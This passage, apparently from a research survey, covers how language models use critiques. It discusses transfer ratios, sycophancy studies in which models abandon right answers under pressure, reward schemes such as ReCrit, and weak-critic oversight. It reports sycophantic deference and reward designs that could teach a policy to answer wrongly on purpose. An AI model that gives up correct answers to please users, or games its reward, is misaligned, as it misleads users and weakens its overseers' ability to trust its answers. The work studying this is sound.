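| Trained policy | 44 | 60 | 55 |
| Gain from training | 4 | 10 | 7 |

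The trained policy scores 5 points lower with the new critic than with the old one, but the untrained policy also loses 2 points, so the new critic is less helpful in general. It is better to compare the gains from training. Let $G(\kappa)$ be the gain with critic $\kappa$, and let $\kappa'$ be the new critic. The raw transfer ratio is

$$T_{\text{raw}} = \frac{G(\kappa')}{G(\kappa)} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.70.$$

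This seems to show that 70 per cent of the skill transfers. But training also raised accuracy by 4 points when there was no critique to follow. That part of the gain comes from being better at second attempts, and it would appear with any critic. Subtracting it from both gains leaves the part that depends on feedback:

$$T_{\text{feedback}} = \frac{G(\kappa') - G(\text{retry})}{G(\kappa) - G(\text{retry})} = \frac{7-4}{10-4} = 0.50.$$

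Only half of the improvement in using critiques has transferred to the new critic. If the gain with the new critic had been 4 points, the raw ratio would still have been 0.40, even though none of the feedback-specific improvement would have transferred. A negative feedback-specific ratio would mean that training had made the policy worse at using the new critic, relative to plain retries.

The calculation requires precise measurements. With 1,000 independent answers in each condition and accuracies near 50 per cent, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The feedback-specific gain with the new critic combines four accuracies, so its standard error is about 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3-point gain. Researchers could reduce the error by using the same problems in every condition and sampling several revisions of each answer, and they could measure how much policies vary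 by repeating the training. The ratio is also unstable when the gain with the old critic is small. In the MulFeRL comparison, training with critiques added only one or two points to what a policy gained from their content, and dividing by such a small number would give almost no information about transfer. Researchers should therefore report the gains as well as the ratio.

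## Critiques that are wrong or misleading

Most of the teachers in these experiments had seen the reference solution, so their critiques were usually right. Users and weaker models make more mistakes. With these critics, a policy can keep a wrong answer by rejecting a correct critique, or abandon a right answer by accepting a mistaken one. Researchers usually call it sycophancy when a policy abandons a right answer because of a user's mistaken critique.

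Suppose three policies each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A critic objects to every answer, so for each policy 40 critiques are sound and 60 are unsound. For simplicity, assume that accepting a sound critique always corrects the answer and accepting an unsound one always makes a right answer wrong.

| Policy | Sound critiques rejected (of 40) | Unsound critiques accepted (of 60) | Right answers after revision |
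|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 36 | 0 | 64 |
| Compliant | 12 | 24 | 64 |
| Selective | 12 | 3 | 85 |

The stubborn and compliant policies have the same accuracy after revision, although they make opposite mistakes. If the critic objected only to wrong answers, the compliant and selective policies would both score 88, so a test with a well-informed critic would not distinguish them. If the critic objected only to right answers, the compliant policy's score would fall to 36.

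### How training can teach a policy to give in

How much an objection should count depends on how often the critic objects to right answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is right, and let $h$ and $f$ be the rates at which the critic objects to wrong and right answers. After an objection, and before considering its content, the probability that the answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{p f}{p f + (1-p)h}.$$

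Suppose 70 per cent of answers are right ($p = 0.7$) and a critic objects to 80 per cent of the wrong ones ($h = 0.8$). If it also objects to one right answer in ten, 23 per cent of its objections are mistaken. That share rises to 70 per cent if it objects to right answers as often as wrong ones.

In the DeepMind dialogues $f$ is zero, so the policy is never rewarded for keeping its first answer after a comment. Klissarov and colleagues leave open whether their training encourages sycophancy. Their tests with a teacher can't settle this, because the teacher again comments only on wrong answers.

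A policy can also become easier to mislead without seeing any critiques in training. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model was trained first on a stronger model's reasoning, then on its own correct answers, and finally with DPO. After each stage, the researchers told it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. It abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its right answers, against 3 to 6 per cent after a neutral request to review them, and corrected about 6 per cent of its wrong ones. Accuracy was lower after the objection than after the neutral request, by 3.7 points at the first stage and 9.2 at the last.

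Even the final model was right only about 41 per cent of the time, so the objection was correct more often than not. Accepting it still did harm because the model rarely produced a better answer.

### How often models abandon right answers

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in four open models. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. A model that answered incorrectly received a note with evidence for the right answer. The researchers also tested presenting this note as the user's own opinion. The table gives average percentages across four question sets.

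| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note | Wrong answers corrected after the same note as a user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The two Llama models abandoned correct answers when pressured without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. All four models also used evidence less when it was presented as a user's opinion.

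A claim's source can affect whether models accept the claim, even when no evidence is given. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told four models that either an expert or a majority had chosen a particular wrong option. The models switched from a right answer to that option in 41.1 per cent of cases when told an expert had chosen it, and in 12.5 per cent when told a majority had.

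Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct after showing four small models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9 per cent when the peers were all wrong. Peers who were all right had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers corrected to 51.5 per cent, from 32.7 per cent with a divided group.

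The comparison exaggerates the difference. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the baseline already favoured the right answer. The rates with unanimous groups, 62.9 and 51.5 per cent, are much closer, and Qu and colleagues note that questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost regardless of whether they were right, abandoning 95.5 per cent of its right answers and correcting 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

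Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On moral questions, they ranked the models by how much they changed their verdicts when a user stated the opposite opinion, and again by how much they changed them when a user merely disputed the verdict. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero, so a model's resistance to one kind of objection does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

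Six of the models also did arithmetic, where a change of answer is either a correction or a mistake. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculations in 70 to 91 per cent of replies, up from 15 per cent, and most of those with calculations ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting how often each model changed its answer would make both look sycophantic, though Sonnet 4.6 was mostly correcting itself.

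Nearly all the objections in these experiments are claims given without supporting reasons. The experiments do not measure how models respond to a detailed critique that describes a plausible but non-existent error, which a competent critic model could easily write.

### Training a model to accept and resist

The obvious remedy is to train on both correct and misleading critiques. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, harmed the other ability, while training on a balanced mixture improved both.

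Ma and colleagues got less consistent results. On a set of fact-checking questions, DPO training to resist pressure lowered the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned, by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after a note, by 53.7 points. Training on both objectives together made models abandon fewer right answers and correct more wrong ones, for at least one presentation of the evidence, in 10 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best before training, accounted for three of the six failures. The researchers found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviours, which may explain why changing one so often affects the other.

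Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, use reinforcement learning instead (they are not the *LLMRefine* group). Their policy answers a science question, receives a comment that is opposing, neutral or supportive at random, and answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
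| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Because the comments are random, their tone is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Xu and colleagues argue that with only opposing comments, the policy could learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized.

A reward for the final answer alone also scores keeping a right answer 1 point higher than spoiling it. The new reward raises this difference to 1.6 points and scores correcting a mistake 1.1 points higher than leaving it, so it puts more weight on not spoiling right answers than on correcting wrong ones. It also gives a higher reward for correcting a mistake than for being right from the start, which might teach a policy to begin with a mistake. Xu and colleagues train mainly on the second answer, which should reduce this risk, although they give other reasons for that choice.

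Their ablation on Qwen3.5-9B shows how accuracy can hide both errors. The figures are shares of all questions, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Training | Mistakes corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.89 | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| ReCrit, without the extra module | 8.11 | 1.68 | 6.43 |
| ReCrit, with the extra module | 13.54 | 4.58 | 8.97 |

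With the ordinary reward, the policy corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong, and the net gain hardly changed. ReCrit's training improved both measures. The extra module, a separately trained model that reads the candidate answers and chooses the final one, added more corrections but nearly tripled the share of right answers made wrong.

The comments contain no information about the question, so the corrections must come from the policy rechecking its own reasoning. ReCrit usefully teaches a policy to disregard a critic's tone, but not to judge a critic's argument.

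### A weaker model as the critic

If AI systems become better than their overseers at a task, the overseers' critiques will often be wrong or vague. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having a small model criticise a larger one. They argue that a critic can point out that an answer has missed a condition without being able to solve the problem, and that a strong model can often then correct the answer.

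The first tests involved no training. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, answered a question, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. On a single try, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond and from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and content. In a separate test on 60 AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025, critiques from a 1.7B Qwen3 model helped the 8B model solve two more problems, raising accuracy from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent.

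Jin and colleagues then gave Phi-4 several tries at each question, using the same critique for all of its answers to that question. Where such critiques existed, the "best" critique had earlier turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the reverse. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one right answer.

| Critique | GPQA Diamond, 4 tries | GPQA Diamond, 16 tries | IFEval, 4 tries | IFEval, 16 tries |
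|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| A separate critique for each answer | 77.3 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| Best | 80.3 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| Random | 72.2 | 87.4 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| Worst | 68.2 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 |

With four tries on GPQA Diamond, the worst misleading critiques lowered Phi-4's score by 6.6 points compared with no critiques. On IFEval, even the worst critiques were much better than none. With 16 tries, they produced nearly four fifths of the gain from ordinary critiques, which suggests that much of the benefit came from writing a second draft. The study has no retry baseline to show how much.

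The gain on GPQA Diamond is also less impressive than it looks. It is 1.5 points with one try and 6.6 with 16, so the critiques may mainly have made the answers more varied. The questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include at least one right answer 99 per cent of the time. If a critique turns a right answer into a wrong one, the 16-try score doesn't fall as long as another try succeeds.

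### On-Policy Critique Distillation

The training method, On-Policy Critique Distillation (OPCD), tries to keep only the helpful critiques. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises each one, and the strong model revises them. A critique has to pass two checks:

$$\text{keep} = r_{\text{outcome}} \times r_{\text{rubric}}.$$

The outcome check is 1 if the revision is correct and 0 otherwise. The rubric check is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful as guidance, and 0 otherwise. The rubric check is necessary because a revision can be correct despite a poor critique. The outcome check doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong, so a critique that falsely objects to a right answer passes this check if the model ignores it.

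The distillation step has the same form as SDPO's, with the weak model's critique as the feedback given to the self-teacher. The strong model then writes new answers, the weak model critiques them, and the cycle repeats.

Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4 on 2,500 instruction-following examples and tested it on IFEval. Its average accuracy rose from 61.6 per cent to a peak of 68.7 and was almost the same at the end. For science they used Qwen3-4B, with a 1.7B model as the critic, on GPQA questions outside the Diamond set. Average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent but fell back to 39.3 by the last epoch. The share of these questions with at least one right answer in eight tries rose from 70.2 per cent to a peak of 76.9 in that last epoch, so no single version of the model achieved both peaks. The researchers identified them from the test questions.

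The results tables compare OPCD only with the untrained model. GRPO could have used the same information about which answers were correct without a critic, so it is unclear how much the weak critiques added. The filter also removes bad critiques before the policy can learn from them, so OPCD does not train the policy to reject them.

### Overseers who cannot check the answer

OPCD's outcome check is hard to use when the work is beyond the overseer, which is the problem that motivates the method. The check requires someone to recognise a correct revision, and this is easy only with an answer key. If the overseer's judgement replaces the key, some persuasive mistakes will pass. Suppose 30 per cent of revisions are correct, and the overseer accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the incorrect ones. Only 49 per cent of the accepted revisions will then be correct. The rubric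 check might remove some of the bad critiques, but an overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right will also struggle to tell whether a critique of it is useful.

Overseers could train a model on problems with known answers and hope that the improvement carries over to harder work. The experiments do not test this, because the test questions were similar to the training questions. Results from a single unfiltered try are more relevant to such an overseer, because that method needs no answer key. The gains are encouraging on IFEval but small on the other two tests.

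### Receptive and selective models

The main argument for receptive models is that people must be able to correct them. A model that is confident in a mistake will judge sound criticism of it to be unsound, so a rule to yield only when persuaded is least reliable when correction matters most. There is good evidence that models can be too stubborn. *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, for example, found models that failed to use nearly perfect feedback. A model's own working can make it more stubborn. Huang and Zhang showed Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer presented as its own, sometimes with a full calculation that contained one error. Including the calculation made two kinds of challenge 29 and 41 points less effective at getting the model to give up the answer.

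The argument for selective models is that critics also make mistakes. A researcher checked a sample of HINT's diagnoses and found that 17 per cent were wrong, and the critics that Xi and colleagues trained with simple rewards became either too cautious or too aggressive. A model that accepts every critique passes such errors on to its user, and anyone can make it give a false answer by objecting to the true one. Models abandon right answers at high rates, so this is a practical problem, at least for small open models.

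The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because a model can obey a person's instruction to stop or use a different method while stating that it still thinks its answer was right. Sycophancy experiments score the model's final answer, so they provide little evidence about whether it will obey such an instruction.

To tell whether an answer is true, a model needs some way to check it. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that several peers agreed on a different answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They tried five prompts meant to make the models harder to mislead. The strongest, which asked a model to reflect before answering, raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but lowered the share of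 their peers' correct answers that they adopted by 15.3 points. A prompt that Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid this trade-off had the same problem.

Asking the models to work through the question first worked better on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often derive the answer. The share of their own right answers that they kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of their peers' correct answers that they adopted rose by 9.6 points. On subjects that depend on recall, neither share changed reliably. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or running a tool would help where reasoning does not, but they have not tested this.
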